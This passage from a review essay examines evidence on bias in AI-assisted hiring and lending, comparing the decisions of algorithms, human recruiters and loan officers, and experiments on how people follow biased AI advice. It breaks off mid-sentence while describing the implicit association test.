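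This corrects a common account of the problem, including the earlier example of ten employers who share a model and a cut-off. In that example, each employer's decision is fixed, even if the employer runs out of better candidates. A shared model makes it more likely that a given applicant fails all ten screenings, but if the firms fill the same number of vacancies, someone else gets the job.

The reply is less convincing about repeated exclusion. Critics worry that a shared algorithm will leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to recent job performance and new qualifications, so its rankings will change. The pymetrics models use neither. They score applicants on games that each person can take only once every 330 days, so someone who does badly cannot improve the result for most of a year, whatever they learn in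 the meantime.

The effect of a single shared algorithm on protected groups depends on how biased it is. If it were extremely biased against a group, it would exclude the group's members from every firm, whereas with a mixture of algorithms some firms would probably remain open to them. A fair algorithm would protect them at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one ranking. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since researchers could check hundreds of positions at once using one vendor's records. But they needed the vendor's consent, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

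Hedden and Raghavan find it more convincing to argue that several independent algorithms can together bring more information to hiring than one can. They describe a model in which each of two firms does better by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, yet the two hire weaker candidates on average than if both had kept their own. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether competing firms could do this in practice.

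Dependence on one vendor also carries risks unrelated to exclusion. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the 100 largest US companies used HireVue as of May 2023, so a long failure at HireVue could delay hiring across the economy. They also warn that competitors who pool their data through one vendor may compete less for staff.

On balance, uniformity alone is a weak objection to a shared model. A stronger objection is that the people it misjudges may have no way to correct its errors. A vendor could reduce that harm by letting applicants retake an assessment sooner, whether or not its models treat groups equally.

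### The missing comparison with staff

Neither adverse impact nor systemic rejection shows that the employers would have done better without the software. Stanford HAI says the pymetrics study shows that these tools "increase racial bias", but the study cannot show an increase because it has no record of how recruiters would have judged the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues mention Kline and colleagues' estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in 7% of the jobs in their experiment. That figure cannot be ranked against the 10.6%, because it measures the response to a name among equivalent applicants, while the 10.6% measures differences in selection among real applicants who may differ in other ways.

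The study also cannot show how much of the gap is AI bias in the sense of an unjustified difference. That depends on whether the games predict performance in each job and whether a less discriminatory model would have predicted it equally well. Employers could find out by following Bana's advice, in the interview with Smith, to let a random sample of applicants past the algorithm and see how they fare. If recruiters then assessed that sample without seeing the model's recommendations, the employer could compare the recruiters' assessments with those recommendations for the same people.

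## Studies in which people and algorithms judge the same cases

The pymetrics records showed gaps in a vendor's recommendations, but not whether recruiters would have produced smaller ones. To find out whether a biased model is worse than the staff it replaces, researchers need decisions by both on the same cases, or on cases randomly divided between them.

Comparing a recruiter's decisions one year with a model's the next can make the model look fairer than the recruiter when it is not, because the applicants may have changed. Suppose the payroll firm replaces its recruiter with a model and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Over the same period, the share of female applicants with a payroll certificate rises from 24% to 48%. The recruiter used to advance 80% of applicants with a certificate and 30% of the rest. At those rates, the recruiter would have advanced 54% of the women and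 60% of the men among the new applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is closer to parity than the model's 0.85.

If a recruiter and a model judge the same applicants, differences between applicants cannot explain a difference in results. But the firm can act on only one of the two decisions about each applicant, so it may never learn how the other's choices would have turned out. If the firm instead assigns each applicant at random to either the recruiter or the model, it can track how the people selected by each do in the job, but it needs many applicants because the two groups are alike only on average.

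A large sample does not by itself show what caused a result. The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that the audit cannot separate the effects of the vendor, the staff, the data and the process, because nobody varied one while holding the others constant.

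### Choosing the baseline

An algorithm can look harmful or harmless depending on what it is compared with. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes between real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, and hypothetical decisions in a world without discrimination. He describes a program that a British medical school used in the 1980s to select students. It had learned from earlier admissions decisions and discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal observed that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The program was unfair compared with an ideal selector but, on the journal's account, no worse than the school's own staff.

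The right baseline depends on the question. An organisation deciding whether to automate should compare the algorithm with its actual staff, who will make the decisions if it does not automate. A court deciding whether a practice is lawful will not accept it just because the previous practice was worse. Most models advise people rather than replace them, so the organisation also needs to know how well staff decide with the model's help, which may be better or worse than either does alone.

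### Recruiters and an algorithm at a Danish job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared human recruiters, an algorithm, and the two combined at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy, usually 15 to 25 per job. The search results hide each candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender. In 2023 Jobindex added an algorithm that recommends 100 candidates at the start of each search. Recruiters can look through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own.

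The data covers 58,765 jobs and 1.35 million contacts between April 2023 and July 2025. To see what the algorithm would have done alone, Kaya and Bogers took, for each job, as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted. They inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. For each month they calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, counting everyone whose CV was online. The table gives the averages over 27 months.

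| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The algorithm on its own was furthest from parity. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Its developers trained it on candidates' responses to recruiters' messages, so it had the most data on people recruiters had chosen to contact, and nobody retrained it during the study.

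The comparison between the algorithm and the joint decision is the most reliable because it uses the same jobs for both. Where recruiters checked the list, the algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. These recruiters changed the outcome far more than the doctors did in the study of the health-care algorithm.

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that the combination is fairer than recruiters alone, and "more than the sum of its parts". This conclusion is much less certain. They report an advantage of 0.063, but their averages imply 0.041. More importantly, recruiters chose which jobs to check the list for, partly based on the job's difficulty and sector, and the ratio varies enormously between kinds of work.

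The algorithm's own choices give a rough idea of how much the mix of jobs matters. Its ratio was 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 on all jobs. If every job counts equally, its ratio on the skipped jobs was about 0.68. The algorithm was about 0.03 closer to parity on the checked jobs before any recruiter acted, so the mix of jobs could account for most of the 0.041 difference. To settle the question, Jobindex would have to show the list for a random half of its vacancies.

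The overall ratios also count every CV, whether or not the person could do the job, so a large number of vacancies for electricians would lower them. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates only with others in the same line of work, women were still contacted at a lower rate than men in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 even in childcare, where 64% of the CVs are women's. Among executives and board members it was 1.39, in women's favour. These figures do not account for differences in experience within each category.

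Individual prejudice does not seem to explain much of the gap, since differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation between jobs. The ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely. When they worked without the list, it was 0.687 for the candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Most of the gap was already in the search results, before the recruiter had judged any individual candidate. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers hired, but contacting more women did not lower the share of candidates who replied with interest.

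### The same interviews scored by recruiters and by software

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had human evaluators and an AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews, whereas the recruiters and algorithm at Jobindex dealt with the same jobs but not always the same people. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Applicants recorded answers to five questions without an interviewer present. A widely used commercial AI tool and four professional evaluators from a recruitment firm then scored the answers on the same criteria.

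The two would have drawn up quite different shortlists:

| | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed the interview | 59% | 32% |
| Top quarter by the evaluators' scores | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| Top quarter by the AI tool's scores | 48.1% | 37.4% |

The minority applicants were mainly Black and Hispanic. These shares give an impact ratio of about 0.85 for women on the evaluators' shortlist. On the AI tool's shortlist, men are the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of about 0.64, and the ratio for white and Asian applicants is about 0.79. Only the evaluators' shortlist passes the four-fifths rule.

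To find out whether the AI's or the evaluators' scores were the better guide to ability, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. The same difference in the evaluators' scores was associated with a 3.9-point increase, which fell to 0.9 points when the analysis included both scores.

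This favours the AI tool, but less than it seems to. In the analysis that includes both scores, the difference between them is significant only at the 10% level. The AI score alone explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the evaluators' scores explained 0.6%. Finding a new job also depends on other employers, whose decisions may be biased too.

The AI tool also worked from different material, reading only transcripts while the evaluators watched or listened to the applicants. The evaluators may have marked women and minority applicants down because of how they looked or sounded, in which case giving the evaluators transcripts might have removed the difference without any AI. Avery and colleagues also found that the evaluators' scores for the first answer predicted their scores for the other four, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI tool.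 The evaluators' scores drifted over the working day as well. These patterns explain why the human scores were less informative, but not why they were lower for women.

Automation also affected who took part. Applicants were randomly assigned to record an interview, attend a live one online or, in a control group, only confirm their interest. In the control group 85% continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those asked to record one. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording, but equally likely to continue in the control group. As a result, the remaining pool was about 5 points more male. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this, because the women who dropped out had no scores.

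In this experiment, the AI tool's preference for women was larger than the loss from the recording stage. An employer that records interviews and has people score them would get the disadvantages of both recording and human scoring. In a separate experiment with 606 people in similar occupations, participants expected more competition in a recorded interview and considered it less fair, which may explain why applicants drop out.

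### When software conducts the interview and people decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of AI in hiring covered here, run with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the trial randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human and the rest to a choice between the two. In every group a human recruiter, not the AI, reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

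Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI agent and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Of all applicants in the AI group, 5.42% were still in the job after a month, compared with 4.62% in the other group, so recruiters had not simply lowered their standards and hired people who soon left. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

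The evidence on bias comes from a survey in which 5.98% of respondents interviewed by a person felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI agent. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a Chicago Booth article from Jabarian's university, concludes from this that the AI interviewers appear to have avoided some of the biases found in other studies.

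That conclusion goes further than the survey supports. Only 14% of the people invited completed it, and only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. At the AI group's rate, 12 would have reported it, so the result rests on a difference of about ten people. Applicants may also be less inclined to suspect a machine of prejudice, whether or not it treats them equally. And a biased recruiter could still reject an applicant who felt fairly treated in the interview. A direct test would compare the offer rates of men and women in each group, which a trial of this size could do precisely.

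The trial shows that changing the interviewer can change how recruiters decide. The AI agent covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Recruiters gave its interviews higher scores than the ones they had conducted themselves, but then relied less on the interview and more on the language test. That shift could help one group and hurt another if their test results differ. Some 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical problems.

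When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI agent, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. A firm that offers a choice therefore can't directly compare the results of its human and AI interviews. How far the findings apply elsewhere is also unclear, because they come from one company, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

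### Automated and manual lending to small businesses

Lending provides the clearest case of people doing worse than software. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, the United States' 2020 scheme to help small firms through the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government fixed the amount at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll and guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to worry about whether a borrower would repay. This removed the usual justification for statistical discrimination, and it spared the researchers the usual difficulty of controlling for risk.

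Lenders had to decide whom to serve first because they received far more applications than they could handle. Small banks mostly processed applications by hand, while financial technology companies (fintechs) had automated the work. Howell and colleagues used names and locations, which loan officers could also see, to estimate the race of the owners of 4.2 million borrowing firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the fintechs' loans, 6.2% of the four largest banks' loans and 3.3% of the small banks' loans.

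Most of this difference came from the firms' circumstances rather than from decisions about similar applicants. Black-owned firms tended to need small loans, which automation makes profitable, and fintechs also serve areas where banks have few branches. Before any adjustment, Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech. Among firms similar in location, industry and loan size, the gap was 12.1 points. Black-owned firms may also have preferred to apply to fintechs.

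Two further comparisons deal with these problems. The first uses Lendio, an online marketplace that passed about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintechs. Applicants could not choose where their application went, and the allocation was close to random. At fintechs, Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan. At conventional lenders they were 3.9 percentage points, or 12.3%, less likely, an impact ratio of about 0.88. Many firms turned down by a bank did not find another lender, so among firms sent to conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to end up with no loan from the programme.

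The second comparison is between small banks that automated their loan processing during the programme and similar banks that did not. The share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points at the banks that automated, relative to the others, from a starting point of 4.4%. The rise was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan and firm characteristics. It was larger in places with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues measured using racist Google searches, tests of bias and other indicators. This pattern and the absence of credit risk suggest taste-based discrimination by staff.

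Fraud and weaker finances do not explain the results. The banks' habit of serving existing customers first does not explain them either, among firms whose bank records the researchers could see. But the software in this study did a much simpler job than most AI, checking documents such as payroll records against fixed rules without predicting anything about the borrower. The study therefore shows what happens when a lender takes discretion away from its staff, but not whether a predictive model would have been fair.

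### Mortgages, where the algorithm has something to predict

In American mortgage lending, many applications go through government-run automated underwriting systems, which assess risk without information on the applicant's race. The lender makes the final decision, so researchers can compare a human and an algorithmic judgement of the same application.

In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that differences in recorded risk, such as credit scores and the size of the debt, explain most of the gap. Risk factors available to the underwriting systems but not to the researchers explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

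So the lenders' staff seem to have added little to the gap. But the race-blind systems also approved minority applicants less often, which means that handing the decision to them would leave most of the disparity in place. Whether that disparity is unjustified depends on whether credit scores predict repayment equally well for each group. If they understate some groups' ability to repay, controlling for them hides bias, as with the diploma in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

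### Where people came out worse and where algorithms did

People showed more bias than software in the pandemic loan programme, and the evidence is strong because applicants could not choose their lender and carried no risk. At Jobindex, the algorithm showed more bias than people did. In the scoring of recorded interviews, the evaluators and the AI tool leaned in opposite directions, and nobody has shown which was closer to the applicants' real ability. In mortgage lending, people and algorithms both produced a gap, and most of it came from information that both used.

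The two studies of recruitment had different results, so no simple rule about the sector fits. Knowing that a model learned from people also does not seem to be enough to predict the results. The Jobindex algorithm learned from responses to recruiters' past choices and favoured men. The interview tool learned from expert ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, yet it scored women higher than the human evaluators did.

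The results fit better with what the staff could see about the applicants. Loan officers saw the names of business owners, and the interview evaluators saw or heard the applicants. In both cases people treated the disadvantaged group less favourably than the software did. The Jobindex recruiters worked with names, photographs and gender hidden, and they came closer to parity than the algorithm. Three studies of such different tasks cannot establish that hiding these details made the difference. But an employer comparing a model with its current staff should also test a third option, in which the same staff judge the same applicants without knowing who they are.

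## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Organisations usually leave the final decision to a person, partly as a safeguard against a model's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and miss errors that a person could have caught.

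In records of real decisions, doctors hardly corrected the health-care algorithm's scores, while Jobindex's recruiters departed considerably from their algorithm's list. Nobody varied the advice in either case, so the records cannot show what the same people would have done with different advice. In an experiment, researchers can give comparable people different recommendations and measure how closely their choices follow the advice.

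### Participants who copied a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 American adults online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, eight of them high-paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and helped disguise the purpose of the study. All were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT and used ratings from a separate group of people to pick four of similar quality for each job.

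Participants completed one scenario without AI and then three with simulated recommendations, in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate.
- Moderately biased advice copied the racial preferences of three real language models, or reversed them.
- Severely biased advice recommended only candidates from one group.

The researchers discarded scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, along with some that contained faulty recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios. Anyone choosing three of the four qualified candidates has to take two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often two of the three were white.

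| Advice | High-paid jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
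| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased AI, their choices stayed within about six percentage points of its recommendations, whichever group it favoured. With severely biased AI, their choices matched its recommendations 85% to 91% of the time.

These percentages are shares of shortlists, not candidates' chances of selection. If 90% of shortlists contain two white candidates and one non-white candidate, and the rest contain the reverse, a white candidate has a 95% chance of selection and a non-white candidate 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. At the moderate level of 75%, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios are below four-fifths, although the same people had chosen almost evenly for these jobs without advice.

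Participants who took an implicit association test before screening résumés were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs than those who took it afterwards. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, reported this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. Task order had a significant effect that varied by type of job, but no individual comparison was significant. The analysis also did not show that taking the test first made people less likely to follow the AI. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so the test may have worked mainly by reminding them about stereotypes.

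The main limit of the experiment is that participants lost nothing by following the AI. They received a flat fee, nobody got a job, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so it was reasonable to use the recommendation to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can determine the choice between similar candidates, a common situation in shortlisting, but not that people would follow an AI that recommended clearly weaker ones. Participants also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern.

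### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

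About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

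The discriminatory ("generic") AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

A hypothetical example shows how weak compliance can still transmit bias. Suppose a recruiter chooses between an equally good man and woman in each of 1,000 pairs, and would choose 500 of each without advice. A model recommends the man in 800 pairs, and the recruiter takes its advice 55% of the time:

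men chosen = 800 × 55% + 200 × 45% = 530

Women get the other 470 places, which gives an impact ratio of 0.89. If the recruiter followed the advice 90% of the time, as in the severe conditions of the résumé experiment, men would get 740 places and the ratio would fall to 0.35. Ignoring most of the advice reduces the harm, but the remaining influence always favours men.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. That does not prove that they used it selectively, because someone who prefers men will often agree with a model that prefers men, even without looking at its advice. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups. This counts against selective use, and also against the worry that a fair score would give prejudiced staff a more accurate starting point from which to discriminate.

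### Admissions officers with real applicants

Showing a biased score to people deciding real applicants' futures would be unethical. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building two models that predicted admission to a selective American university about equally well. One was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. In the 2022 admissions round, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, and which model's score they saw was random.

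The models gave 14,305 applicants different scores, two points apart on average. The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect among minority applicants or those who were the first in their family to attend university. They conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

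This is the best evidence from a real institution that experts can resist arbitrary differences in a model's output. But the university admitted only 5.4% of applicants, so a small effect in percentage points could matter. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Applicants whose lower score was shown had roughly a 4% chance of admission, so an effect at the top of that range would mean that showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by about a quarter.

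The experiment also did not compare a biased score with an unbiased one. Both models learned from the university's past decisions, so any bias they shared would have been present whichever score the officers saw. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the officers were correcting the model. The officers may have given the score little weight.

### Students who learned to offset a biased AI

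Feedback may help people resist bias. In a 2021 working paper, *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, Luong, Kumar and Lang asked 63 American business students to assess 100 past loan applications over ten rounds. The researchers divided the applications at random into two invented groups, Purple and Orange, so the students had no existing prejudice about them. Each group had 25 good loans and 25 bad ones.

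| | Good loans the AI rejected | Bad loans the AI approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased AI, both groups | 20% | 20% |
| Biased AI, Purple | 60% | 20% |
| Biased AI, Orange | 20% | 60% |

In each round the students made a first decision, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Afterwards they learned how the loans had turned out and how often they and the AI had been right. They earned 20 cents for each correct decision and lost 40 cents for each bad loan they approved.

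The biased AI influenced the students. The gap between Purple and Orange in the share of good loans rejected was 8 percentage points larger among students with the biased AI than among those with the unbiased one. For bad loans approved, the difference was about 10 points. The biased AI's own gaps were 40 points, so about a fifth to a quarter of its bias reached the final decisions. In the last five rounds, students with the biased AI made the lender $4,546 more per round than that AI would have made alone, while students with the unbiased AI made $2,395 less than the unbiased AI would have made alone.

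The biased AI was right 60% of the time and the unbiased one 80%, so the students may have learned that the biased AI was often wrong rather than that it was unfair to Purple applicants. Warwick Business School's *The AIs have it* argues that people reduce AI bias effectively only within a framework that rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones. The experiment cannot establish that, because all the students had the same payments and feedback.

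The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment with the opposite result. People did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Learning is probably even harder in most organisations than it was for the students, because staff seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

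### When people follow, resist or pick among recommendations

The amount of other information people have seems to matter. In the résumé experiment, little except the recommendation distinguished the qualified candidates. Admissions officers had essays and references, and the university presented the score as a rough signal rather than a recommendation. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment by Lu and Zhang at an Asian microloan company. Combining more information about borrowers with explanations of the machine's output reduced gender bias and made loan officers' predictions more accurate, which Lu and Zhang attribute to closer engagement with the cases.

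Knowing that an algorithm makes mistakes may also weaken its influence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), reviewers compared pairs of faces after seeing an algorithm's verdict. The verdict's measured effect on their judgements was 0.45 when they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, 0.25 when they were told it was 95% accurate and 0.16 when they were told it was 65% accurate. The first figure comes from a separate study, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap.

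People can also rely on algorithms too little. Lee and colleagues review evidence of algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms the human alternative. This distrust protects applicants if the algorithm is more biased than the staff, but harms them if it is less biased. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have discriminated less by gender if they had followed the fair AI completely.

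Selective adherence means following advice when it agrees with one's existing opinion of a group. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, expected that people with negative attitudes towards Turkish applicants would be less likely to correct an algorithm that marked those applicants down. Wilson and colleagues report that participants in the experiment who noticed that the recommendations were biased relied on them less.

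In Wilson and colleagues' data, participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severely biased AI followed common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it went against them. These participants may have recognised only bias that followed the stereotypes. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices.

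In real institutions, human discretion has both helped and harmed. Lee and colleagues describe call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation with harsher terms when the defendant was Black. A human reviewer can therefore correct a model's bias, copy it or add to it. Given this uncertainty, Walter (2023) sensibly concludes that organisations should rely on human oversight only where they have evidence that it prevents harm in the case at hand.

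### Separating the person's choice from the model's

Once a recruiter has seen a model's score, their decision partly reflects the model's judgement. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about AI in lending, recommends that banks set rules for overrides and regularly check how overrides affect mistaken approvals and rejections. These checks are useful, but overrides show only where the person and the model disagreed. When they agree, we can't tell from the record whether the recruiter followed the model or would have made the same decision alone.

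Comparing a decision with the correct one does not always reveal automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people may disagree about what an unbiased outcome would be, for example in hiring. This disagreement makes it hard to show that automation bias swayed the person overseeing the system.

Lee and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it requires no correct answer:

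algorithmic sensitivity = approval rate when people see the higher score − approval rate when they see the lower score

If a recruiter advances 40% of applicants when shown the higher score and 30% of comparable applicants when shown the lower one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The payroll firm could measure this by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores the recruiter sees. It would learn how strongly the scores influence its recruiter but would still need to test the models for any bias they share.

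A simpler method is to ask the recruiter for a decision before showing the score, as Luong and colleagues did with their students. The difference between the first and final decisions gives an estimate of the model's contribution, but it may miss some of it if the recruiter has used the model before, because the model may already have influenced the first decision.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. The model amplified the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent, so leaning towards the more common answer improved its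 predictions.

New participants then judged each set of faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. The share of "sad" responses among their first answers, given before they saw the model's, rose from 50% at baseline to an average of 56% while they worked with it, and reached 61% in the final block. When other people's answers replaced the model's, the share did not rise significantly. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers falsely presented human answers as an AI's, the figure was 32%, so the label itself made people defer more often.

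In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated this share by about 25 percentage points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

The effect also appeared in a social judgement. When the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures of financial managers, 85% of the people shown were white men. After seeing such pictures, participants became more likely to choose a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

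These tasks were short and unlike hiring, and they do not show how long the effect would last in a recruiter. But the results suggest that a firm should record its staff's judgements before it introduces a model. If it waits until staff have used the model for a year, it may mistake bias they picked up from the model for bias they already had.

### Whether anyone notices and complains

People who work with a biased model may not notice that it is unfair, and so may not complain. In an experiment by Luong and colleagues, the biased AI rejected good Purple applicants three times as often as good Orange ones. Students rated whether the AI had treated all applicants equally on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the biased AI gave it 4.8 and those with the unbiased AI gave it 5.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Students trusted the biased AI less, which suggests that they knew something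 was wrong but did not identify it as bias.

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* that participants saw more bias in decisions they attributed to an algorithm than in their own, and were more willing to correct that bias. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this held even when the ratings attributed to the algorithm were secretly the participant's own. The difference remained when participants were offered a cash bonus for matching another participant's judgement of bias.

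Participants saw bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions about as readily as in other people's decisions. The difficulty is therefore in judging oneself, and a colleague might reveal a recruiter's bias as well as an algorithm could. The researchers had asked these participants about bias, so they were looking for it. Luong and colleagues' students, by contrast, were trying to pick good loans and gave their opinion of the AI's fairness only at the end.

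Even people who notice that an algorithm is discriminating may be less motivated to act than if a person were doing it, although the harm to the applicant is the same. Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, because they were less likely to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

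A fall in complaints after an organisation adopts AI is therefore weak evidence that its decisions have become fairer. The applicant survey in the Philippine recruitment trial had the same weakness. Staff may also have come to share the model's biases and so see nothing to report. To find out whether its decisions have improved, an organisation has to compare outcomes across groups, including for people who never complained.

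## Tests of attitudes, stated reasons and model internals

Outcomes can show that a process disadvantages a group, but not what in the recruiter or the model causes the disadvantage. Psychologists look for the cause in people by measuring attitudes, and investigators often ask people for their reasons. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, and with some models they can also examine the internal workings and earlier versions.

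### How the implicit association test works

People may hide a prejudice when asked about it, or not know they have one. The implicit association test tries to get around this by timing people as they sort names and words. A version about gender and work goes as follows:

1. The person practises sorting names, pressing the left key for women and the right key for men.
2. The person practises sorting words, pressing left for family and right for career.
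3. Names and words alternate. Women and family share the left key, and men and career share the right.
4. The names swap sides. After some practice, the person sorts again with men and family on the left, and women and career on the right.

Someone who associates women with family should be slower in step 4 than in step 3. The usual score, which *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* describes, divides this delay by the standard deviation of the person's response times:

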